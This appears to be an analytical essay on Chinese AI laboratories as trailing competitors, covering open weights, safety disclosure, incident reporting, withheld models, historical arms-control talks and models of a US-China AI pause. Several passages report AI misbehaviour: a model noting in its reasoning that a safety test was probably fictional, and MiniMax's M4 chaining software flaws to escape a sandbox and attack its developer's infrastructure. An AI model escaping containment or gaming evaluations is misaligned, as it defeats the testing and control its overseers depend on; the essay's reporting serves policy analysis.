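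Publishing weights helps a Chinese company win users abroad. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send confidential documents to a server in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines, according to ChinaTechNews. The Chinese company gives up some income, though it might have earned little from these customers. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that wide use may matter more to the rest of Asia than who has the smartest new model.

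Outsiders also improve a published model for free. Universities find faults in it, programmers make it run faster, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their software to it. This help is most valuable to a laboratory with few chips and a small staff.

Open weights push prices down too, because any company with enough hardware can offer the same model. A price war began in China in May 2024, when DeepSeek published a cheap model called V2. Within weeks, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%.

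Open weights can weaken the leader by lowering the price it can charge. Suppose a customer values the leader's model at $100 a month and a free model at $80, and the free model costs $30 a month to run. The free model leaves the customer $50 better off, so the leader can charge at most $50. If the free model falls further behind and is worth only $40, the leader can charge up to $90. Open weights therefore reduce the leader's income most when the follower is close behind, and reduce it less if the free model is expensive to run, as some Chinese models were by December 2026.

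Some staff believe in openness for its own sake. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post that the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in September. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and wants it to be open and cheap for everyone. He also writes that he has to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. Although he is frank about his industry, he breaks off a remark about communism in case the censors object.

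Companies outside China have used open weights in the same way. Meta trailed OpenAI when it began publishing its Llama models in 2023, and France's Mistral built its reputation on open weights. In China, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024, when Baidu was one of the country's strongest AI companies. Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had overtaken it. These cases suggest that a company's market position explains whether it publishes weights better than its nationality does, and that it may stop publishing them once it has more to lose.

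### What outsiders can and cannot inspect

Testers who have a model's weights can run any test as often as they need without showing the developer the questions. They can examine the calculations inside the model, or train it further to check for abilities it doesn't normally show. They can also be sure that the model hasn't changed between tests, whereas a company can alter a model on its own servers without telling anyone.

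The weights also let testers read all the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which American companies usually hide or summarise. In an example Chow gives, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario in a safety test was probably fictional. A tester who saw only the final answer might have taken good behaviour at face value.

Models are getting more expensive to inspect as they grow. MiniMax says M4, its December 2026 flagship, has 2.74 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just storing the weights takes about 2.7 terabytes of memory, or ten of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is easily affordable for a government institute but not for many university groups.

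The weights don't show what data the company used, which earlier versions it abandoned, what it found in its own tests, or how its staff use the model internally. If a company discovered before launch that a model sometimes deceived people and trained it until the behaviour seemed to stop, outsiders could test the final version but would not know to look for that problem.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models measures this wider kind of openness in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. The center scores each company on 100 questions about how it builds, tests and distributes its models, with one point for each adequate answer. In the center's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 questions, which all concern training data. It explained how and why it generated artificial training data, and how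 and why it filtered the rest. It did not name its main public datasets or the program that collects its web pages.

In one informative answer that earned no point, DeepSeek wrote that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company said it had not deliberately added such material in the last phase of that training. If so, V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, without deliberate distillation. Outsiders can't check this without the data.

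DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 on the index, close to the American companies that publish no weights for their best models. OpenAI scored 35, Google 41 and Anthropic 46. Meta, which did publish weights, scored 31, and xAI scored 14. IBM led with 95, and Alibaba scored 26. The index is a poor measure of safety because it counts a question about data workers' pay as much as one about dangerous abilities. The scores are still good evidence that publishing weights does not make a company transparent in other ways, and that an American company can be as secretive as a Chinese one.

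### Models that nobody can recall

The main danger of open weights is that anyone can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone change or sell the model. A criminal would ignore a stricter licence, but it would give DeepSeek grounds to act against a careless business.

A company that finds a flaw after releasing a model's weights can only offer a corrected version and hope people switch. The risk can also grow after release, because better software for running agents may make an old model more capable. Testing before release therefore can't fully show how dangerous the same weights will be months later.

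Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or power company can use a downloaded model to search its own systems for flaws without showing them to a foreign supplier. Under DeepSeek's release policy, this counts as a benefit, and staff should consider releasing the riskier models in phases. According to 刘, the policy also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so. Outsiders can use the weights to test both, but the tendency is harder to measure because it varies with the instructions and tools a user gives the model.

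### Nine safety results at launch among 857 models

The most widely quoted figures on Chinese developers' safety disclosures come from SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them (3.6%). For nine of those 31 (1.1% of the total), the result was public by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

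The total of 857 probably makes the record look worse than it is. It averages 95 models per company, far more than the number of flagships any of them has released. Chinese developers often publish one model in many forms. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 in seven sizes, each with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, for 14 models before counting those specialized for coding and mathematics. Few people would expect a full safety report on the smallest. The period also begins almost two years before ChatGPT, when developers anywhere rarely published such results.

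If only one in ten of the 857 was a flagship, and all the published results were for flagships, then 36% of flagships would have a result and about 10% would have had one by launch. Even on these generous assumptions, customers usually had to decide whether to use a new model before seeing any safety results for it. China Economic Review gives no matching count for American companies. It notes that the Chinese companies may have tested in private, so the figures are a better measure of how much they disclosed than of how careful they were.

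Economists have a standard argument for why such silence should not last. Suppose four laboratories have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and customers assume that any laboratory that publishes nothing has the average score, 60. The laboratories scoring 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then expect 40 from the remaining two, so the one with 50 publishes as well, and everyone can guess that the last one scored badly.

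The argument fails if customers don't care about the scores or can't tell whether a silent laboratory has run the tests. Both seem likely here. Buyers compare chatbots on price and ability, and they can't distinguish a company that hid a bad result from one that never tested. A company may even prefer not to test, because a leaked bad result would be worse than no result. A rule requiring every developer to publish the results of certain tests would remove the excuse for skipping them.

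The state sometimes knows more than the public about AI models. In July 2025, the state tester CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. Because CAICT's published results seldom name the models, officials can press a company in private while its customers and foreign researchers learn little.

Disclosure may improve under DeepSeek's new policy. ChinaTechNews reports that the document accompanying each future model must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of how far its most capable models stay below its red lines. If it said only that a model had passed, without giving scores or methods, outsiders would learn little more than they do from the launch itself.

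### Telling officials without telling the public

Chinese companies have stricter duties to report incidents than their public record suggests. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited them with stronger basic accountability than western companies on some measures, partly because Chinese law requires them to report incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, the operator of an ordinary network has four hours to tell the authorities about a serious cybersecurity incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data.

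The reports go to officials, who decide what to tell the public. The rules also define seriousness mainly by damage to networks and data. If a model deceived its testers in a laboratory but caused no outage or leak, the company would probably not have to report it, even though such an incident could be the most useful kind of warning about loss of control.

China's rules on software flaws also require suppliers to tell the government and restrict who else can be told. Since September 2021 a supplier has had two days to report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. If officials treated failures of AI models the same way, they might learn of a new danger quickly while laboratories abroad repeated the same failures.

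California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers some failures that the Chinese rules leave out. For example, large developers must tell a state office within 15 days if a model deceives them outside a test in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. These reports are also confidential, so the main difference is what companies must report.

According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, the Chinese company MiniMax said in December that its model M4 had combined software flaws to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and attack the company's own infrastructure. This came up during evaluations and training, and MiniMax then strengthened its defences. The disclosure was unusually frank. MiniMax had a commercial reason to make it, since it also advertises the model's capabilities,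 but other laboratories can still learn from it.

### Chinese laboratories have begun to hold models back

MiniMax also said that M4 could break modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken, and could find and repair serious unknown flaws in widely used software. It restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and offered them to a few approved research institutions in China. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) describes the code-breaker as a separate model that MiniMax kept for itself and vetted researchers. The two accounts differ on whether MiniMax withheld a whole model or only some of a model's abilities, but in both it withheld some capabilities from the public.

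Ma's article in Global Times, a state newspaper, presents the restrictions as proof that Chinese companies are responsible. It adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced their own limits to prevent misuse. But a closed flagship is not always a sign of concern about safety, since some companies held models back earlier for commercial reasons. In September 2025, Alibaba kept the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, private while releasing those of smaller models.

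Getting closer to the leader should make a follower more secretive. Its best model becomes worth selling and may have abilities that criminals cannot download elsewhere. DeepSeek's release tiers already reflect this. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the tiers do not depend on overall rankings, so the company could hold back a model for its hacking ability alone, even if the model trails overall. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If they do, most of DeepSeek's models can stay open.

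Military use can favor either openness or secrecy. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's models. Armed forces can download open weights without involving the laboratory, so military interest alone gives the laboratory no reason to stop publishing them. But an enemy can download the same weights and look for inputs that confuse the model. An army that came to depend on such a model would want at least its own version kept secret, and might want the same for the laboratory's next model.

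State ownership has not visibly made companies less open about their models so far. State-owned companies joined DeepSeek's second funding round in the autumn, and in December the company repeated its commitment to open weights. Officials could stop a release without owning any shares, and their goal of spreading AI through the economy gives them a reason to allow publication. Ownership would matter more if a state investor wanted exclusive access to a model.

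Limits on travel can make a laboratory more secretive even while it keeps publishing model weights. In March 2025 American newspapers and the technology site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that Chinese authorities had advised AI leaders to avoid the United States. In conversation, researchers often describe failed experiments that they would never write up, so these limits probably reduce what each side learns about the other's mistakes. Some contact continues through go-betweens such as Concordia AI.

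### Showing strength and showing weakness

A trailing power takes a risk whichever way it describes its position. If it admits that it is short of chips, supporters of export controls can argue that the controls work and should be tighter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money, and American supporters of the embargo have quoted him ever since. If it shows that it has nearly caught up, the leader may look for new ways to slow it down. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. American officials were already considering the restriction before the release, so R1 was at most part of the reason.

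Companies and their government also weigh these risks differently. A company that announces a breakthrough gains customers and investors, while any new export controls would also apply to all its Chinese rivals. The government has to consider the harm to the whole industry, so it may want silence when the company wants publicity. MiniMax subtitled its announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", using the chip shortage to advertise efficiency. That helps the company sell its model, but an official in Washington could read it as proof that the controls are working or that they are too weak.

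Leaders withhold models as well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations. MiniMax did something similar with M4 in December, when it announced abilities that it was not releasing and chose who could use them. Both companies disclosed roughly what their models could do, whereas outsiders would have to guess at the abilities of a model that a laboratory never announced.

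Holding models back also distorts the lag itself. If each side waits before releasing its models,

public lag = actual lag + follower's wait − leader's wait.

The actual lag here is the time from when the leader first has a model of a given strength in its own laboratory to when the follower does. Suppose this lag is eight months. The leader waits three and a half months before release, which is roughly the time from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to its public release of a similar model, and the follower waits two weeks. The lag between public releases will then be five months. If the follower becomes more cautious and waits three months, that lag will grow to seven and a half months, although neither side's research has changed.

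This could explain some of the gap that opened in late 2026, though probably not much of it. The abilities MiniMax says it restricted mainly concern hacking and code-breaking, while M4 trailed by 18 points on an index that covers much more. But if Chinese laboratories keep lengthening their tests, as DeepSeek's policy implies, rankings will make them look slower than they are. Officials in Beijing who judge laboratories by those rankings could then mistake caution for failure and press for faster releases.

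## Whether a trailing power will negotiate limits

If the United States and China agreed to limit how fast AI advances, a Chinese laboratory could test for longer without falling further behind. But a trailing government might refuse any limit because the limit would keep it in second place, or it might ask for one because it expects to lose an open contest, and history has clear examples of both.

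### One gap under three kinds of limit

A freeze holds each side at its current level, and a common ceiling sets the same maximum for both. A fixed ratio allows the follower a set fraction of what the leader may have.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power for training its largest models and the follower has 50. If the leader adds 40 units a year and the follower adds 15, the follower falls further behind. If the leader adds 20 and the follower adds 35, the follower catches up. The table shows what each side has after three years, with the leader first. The common ceiling is 120 units for each side, and the fixed ratio allows the leader 120 and the follower 72.

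| Limit | Follower losing ground | Follower catching up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 and 95 | 160 and 155 |
| Freeze | 100 and 50 | 100 and 50 |
| Common ceiling | 120 and 95 | 120 and 120 |
| Fixed ratio | 120 and 72 | 120 and 72 |

A follower that is losing ground would do better under any of these limits. It would have 43% of the leader's computing power with no limit, 50% under the freeze, 60% under the ratio and 79% under the ceiling. A follower that is catching up would have 97% with no limit, so only the ceiling would attract it.

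If both governments cared only about their relative position and expected the same future, no limit could please both. They would need another reason to agree, such as saving money or avoiding a disaster, or they would have to disagree about who is winning.

The choice of what to measure can also favour one side. A ceiling on computing power suits a follower that has few chips but uses them efficiently, because its methods can keep improving. A ceiling on what models can do would remove that advantage. Computing power is easier to check than capability, since inspectors can count chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications, and it relies heavily on limiting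 the size of training runs.

### Two requests from behind

In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called for an international conference on limiting arms. Austria-Hungary was about to buy quick-firing field guns, and Russia, which had just paid for new rifles, could not easily afford to match them. The Russian war minister had first suggested that the two countries agree not to buy the guns for ten years. At The Hague in 1899, Russian delegates proposed a five-year freeze on the size of armies and on military budgets. A German delegate replied that his country was not suffering under the cost of its army, and the proposal failed.

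Russia gained a court of arbitration and some new rules of war from its attempt to negotiate arms limits, but it still bought quick-firing guns. The attempt did Russia little harm, although it made public that the country was short of money.

The Soviet Union gained more from negotiating over missile defence. When President Lyndon Johnson proposed limits in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected them. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, and the United States had nothing comparable. Soviet negotiators became keen on a treaty after the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969, which would have better radars and computers than the Soviet one. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two small sites, later reduced to one. The Soviet Union gave up a nationwide defence that it probably could not have built, and avoided a race in electronics, where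 it was weak.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into a much larger missile defence system than the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. At Reykjavik in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept this research in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. The United States left the treaty in 2002. A trailing power can therefore negotiate a limit on a contest it expects to lose, but the limit may last only as long as the leading power finds it useful.

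### Japan's 60 per cent

Japan accepted a fixed ratio between its naval tonnage and America's, and later rejected it. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage in battleships and similar large warships. Japan settled for 60%, or 315,000 tons against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain. American codebreakers had read the message telling Japan's delegates that they could accept that figure.

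The navy was taking about a third of the Japanese government's budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race with the United States. In return for limits on Japan's fleet, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on many of their western Pacific islands, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer near home.

Many Japanese naval officers found the ratio humiliating, and they gained influence. In 1930 Japan signed another treaty, which limited cruisers and submarines. That year a nationalist shot the prime minister, who later died of his wounds. In 1934 Japan demanded a common ceiling for the three largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan was free of the limits from 1937.

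The treaty had held back the United States, the richer country, more than Japan. Katō had valued that protection, and Japan lost it by leaving. In 1940 Congress approved an enormous expansion of the American fleet. Japan had about 70% of American naval strength in 1941, but its planners expected the figure to drop to around 30% by 1944. Although the treaty had protected Japan, Japanese politicians found its visible ratio of five to three very hard to defend at home.

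### Refusing until the bomb works

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and settle the controls later.

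Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. It refused and tested a bomb in 1949, but by 1950 it faced an American arsenal of about 300 bombs. Accepting the plan might not have prevented this buildup, since the US Senate could have rejected it.

China made a similar choice in 1963, when it refused to join a treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Those three had already run hundreds of tests, while China had yet to run its first. Beijing called the treaty a fraud and tested a bomb above ground the following year. This brought diplomatic isolation and fallout on its own territory.

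China gained a permanent advantage by testing a nuclear weapon early. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested before 1967. China joined in 1992, when the treaty protected its position against newcomers. In 1996, after finishing a last series of tests, it signed a ban on all nuclear testing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the ban.

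China still resists limits on the number of its warheads. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, found no arms-control commitments in the leaders' joint statement. China is enlarging its arsenal, so a freeze would restrict it more than the other two.

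These refusals are only a partial guide to negotiations over AI. In 1946 and 1963 the leaders already had the weapon the follower wanted. In 2026 neither the United States nor China has AI that beats the best human experts at everything, so both could stop before building it. Chinese officials would have much more reason to refuse a limit if they believed an American laboratory had already built it in secret.

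### Why rough equality helped

The Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles once it had roughly as many as the United States. Talks began in November 1969, and a 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. Each side could tell its public that it was ahead in something. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054, but the United States had about twice as many warheads because some of its missiles carried several.

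The Soviet Union gained recognition as an equal, and the United States stopped a Soviet build-up that was adding launchers every year. Neither gave up multiple warheads, so warhead numbers kept rising. American senators disliked the unequal launcher totals and insisted on equal numbers next time. The 1979 treaty set a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, but the Senate never ratified it.

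Rough equality made it easier to win support for these terms, but the wish for secrecy could still prevent a deal. In the 1963 talks, Soviet leaders offered three inspections a year to check for underground tests, while the Americans wanted at least seven, and the treaty did not cover underground tests. Inspection can be especially unwelcome to a weaker side that is bluffing, as Khrushchev was about his missiles in the late 1950s.

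### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI agreement in which cheating is the main danger. The follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader (diffusion). As in Gan's model of competing laboratories, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses the best scientists.

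If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. Suppose the gap in capability is *G*, the follower's own research closes *a* of it each month, and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of whatever remains. The follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

In a simple version with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. In the main simulation, where research speeds up as AI improves, the figure is 81%. These shares follow from the assumed lag and catch-up time, so they don't measure how much China copies.

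Suppose both countries pause but keep doing safety research. Their models stay the same, but they keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

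Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race. For honesty to pay, the chance of being caught must be at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

Reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring as the time available to catch a cheater shrinks. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, and in the main example the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months.

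| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower keeps its six-month lag with no diffusion | Never starts |
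| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. In the main simulation, the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. When it grows at the same rate, the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. This is the most useful result for a lagging power's safety culture, because it gives the leader a selfish reason to share safety methods.

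The last row of the table seems to contradict the idea that a losing follower wants limits. In Gan's model, a follower that would win only 45% of control in a race also gets only 45% under the agreement. It gains safety but no better position, so it is more tempted to cheat. If the agreement gave it half the control, the pause could last until about month 18 by the same formulas, rather than month 10.8. A leader that wants a durable deal may therefore have to offer more than a freeze.

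The model also suggests that a pause is harder to maintain between near equals, yet the missile talks succeeded when the two sides were nearly equal. Equality makes it easier to agree on fair terms, which the model takes as given, but it leaves less time to react to cheating. The shorter reaction time mattered less with missiles, because both countries had thousands of warheads and a few dozen hidden ones would not have changed much. A secret lead in AI could matter far more if AI speeds up its own development.

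The dates depend heavily on the chosen payoffs. A 32% chance of detection also means 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed, which few governments would accept. Gan counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the main simulation the leader would still reach the final milestone first. When the payoffs use the simulation's own risks, in which racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than restart the race. Its threat to restart it becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

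The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes development. If it does, a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower must also complete its own development, the chance is still 79% even with the pause.

### Restraint without a treaty

Two rivals might slow down without signing an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models competition between firms, but it may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the trailing firm always moves at full speed. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or the rival catches up. If the two draw level within safe limits, both advance at the pace of safety research. This resembles a shared limit that rises over time, and the follower doesn't have to stay behind.

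When the firms are level at the edge of what is safe, and the risk beyond it is constant, both prefer the slower pace if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Here *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if they race, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's lowers them at rate *β*. If joint progress at full speed would raise profits by 30% a year and safety research moves at 60% of full speed, racing adds 12 percentage points of profit growth a year, so both firms prefer to slow down if *λ* is above 12% a year. Racing can persist above that rate because each firm may expect the other to race.

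Restraint is harder when progress is hidden. If a new model's abilities stay secret for some time before release, as Mythos Preview's did, the firm that built it can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. Telling a rival government about such models sooner could make restraint easier, though it would also show that government which models are worth stealing.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current round began two years later, when President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support, allies*, an article for a pro-Trump advocacy group, Salvador (2026) quotes Trump as saying that they "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". The subjects included biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

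US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations.

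Xi then visited Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the outcome as a channel for handling AI incidents, another AI dialogue in November and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for any AI, so the name does not mean the two sides are negotiating over machines smarter than people.

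Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involvement" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button, and Bessent described no way to verify compliance.

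None of these steps limits how capable an AI model may become. An incident channel does not slow a follower in the race, and the follower may learn from the leader's accidents.

In public, Xi has sounded more willing to cooperate than Trump. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi again called for joint work on safety in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. This fits the prediction that a trailing power seeks limits, but only weakly supports it, because Xi can safely praise cooperation while Trump is unlikely to agree to anything binding.

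China has also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the suggested headquarters. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that November. Chinese officials have mostly described it as a way to share technology, help poorer countries use AI and coordinate rules. It would give China a leading role among countries that are further behind, without requiring China to stop AI development at any level of capability. It could still be a useful forum for agreeing on tests or incident reports.

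### What the White House accord binds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary promise by American companies, not part of these negotiations. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, then published the two-page text on Truth Social. No Chinese company or foreign government signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord sets out four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

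The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that the measures could later become law, but the companies promised to follow them regardless. It does not cap capability or commit anyone to slowing down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who signed for Nvidia, had resigned by the Shenzhen summit.

A Chinese negotiator therefore has no American limit to match. China could ask its own laboratories for the same four layers without conceding anything in the race. Outside audits in both countries might later help verify a real limit.

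### American calls to slow down, seen from Beijing

Some American companies want to go further. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

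Chinese officials have reasons to be suspicious. The proposals come from companies that are already ahead, and Amodei has long supported restricting chip sales to China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Global Times, a state newspaper, has attacked calls to slow down. Any Chinese supporter of a deal would have to answer the objection reflected in its commentary, though that commentary isn't a negotiating position.

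A proposal could answer part of that objection by making every developer stop at the same level of capability. The leader would stop first and the follower could catch up, whereas the follower would still be behind if every developer had to slow by half. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, uses a shared stopping point. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and large training runs take place only in audited data centres.

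A trailing power might still refuse a shared limit if it expected to overtake the leader or suspected the United States of exempting secret military work. It might also fear that the United States would keep an advantage in chips during the pause and widen its lead afterward. Plan A would therefore need terms for restarting development as well as for pausing it.

### Chips as a grievance and a bargaining chip

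American export controls are the Chinese AI industry's main complaint about Washington, so easing them is an obvious offer in return for limits. The United States has instead been tightening them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, but Bessent said Chinese orders were scarce, according to AsiaOne. An offer of more H200s would therefore give China little reason to accept limits.

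China has leverage too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and Washington is still trying to restore supplies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Discussing AI within the trade talks makes such exchanges possible, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt work on safety.

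Offering a follower chips in exchange for a pause can shorten the pause, because the chips speed up the follower's own research. In Gan's model, a follower that relies less on diffusion and more on its own research can catch up faster after it starts cheating. If its own research speed at a given date and level of capability rises from 13% to 27% of the leader's, and diffusion falls so that the lag stays at six months, the agreement lasts 8 months instead of 18.9. At 42%, it lasts 2.5 months. Selling chips only to data centres that inspectors can visit would reduce this problem, though China might see such visits as a loss of independence.

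Tighter hardware controls have a smaller effect in the model than their political importance suggests. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for these controls, adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion from the leader adds 2.9 months. If these estimates are roughly right, American negotiators could trade some access to chips for better protection against the copying of American models and methods. Beijing may refuse, because it would lose its easiest way of keeping up.

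### Whether either government could carry out a deal

The American officials who negotiate do not control everything they might promise. The Treasury led the September talks, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent has acknowledged that he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have different views on those rules, though he played down the differences in November. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign a less formal agreement, but the next president could withdraw from it. Private companies would also have to do most of the slowing down.

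China's more centralised government has similar problems. Vice Premier He negotiates through the trade channel, but the internet regulator approves public chatbots, the industry ministry promotes AI, and the armed forces have their own projects. In January 2007 the Chinese military destroyed an old satellite with a missile. The foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm the test, and some American officials suspected that the military had not told the diplomats in advance.

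A hotline also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident might leave even less time to respond, so officials on both sides would need permission to share technical details without waiting for their leaders to agree on what to say.

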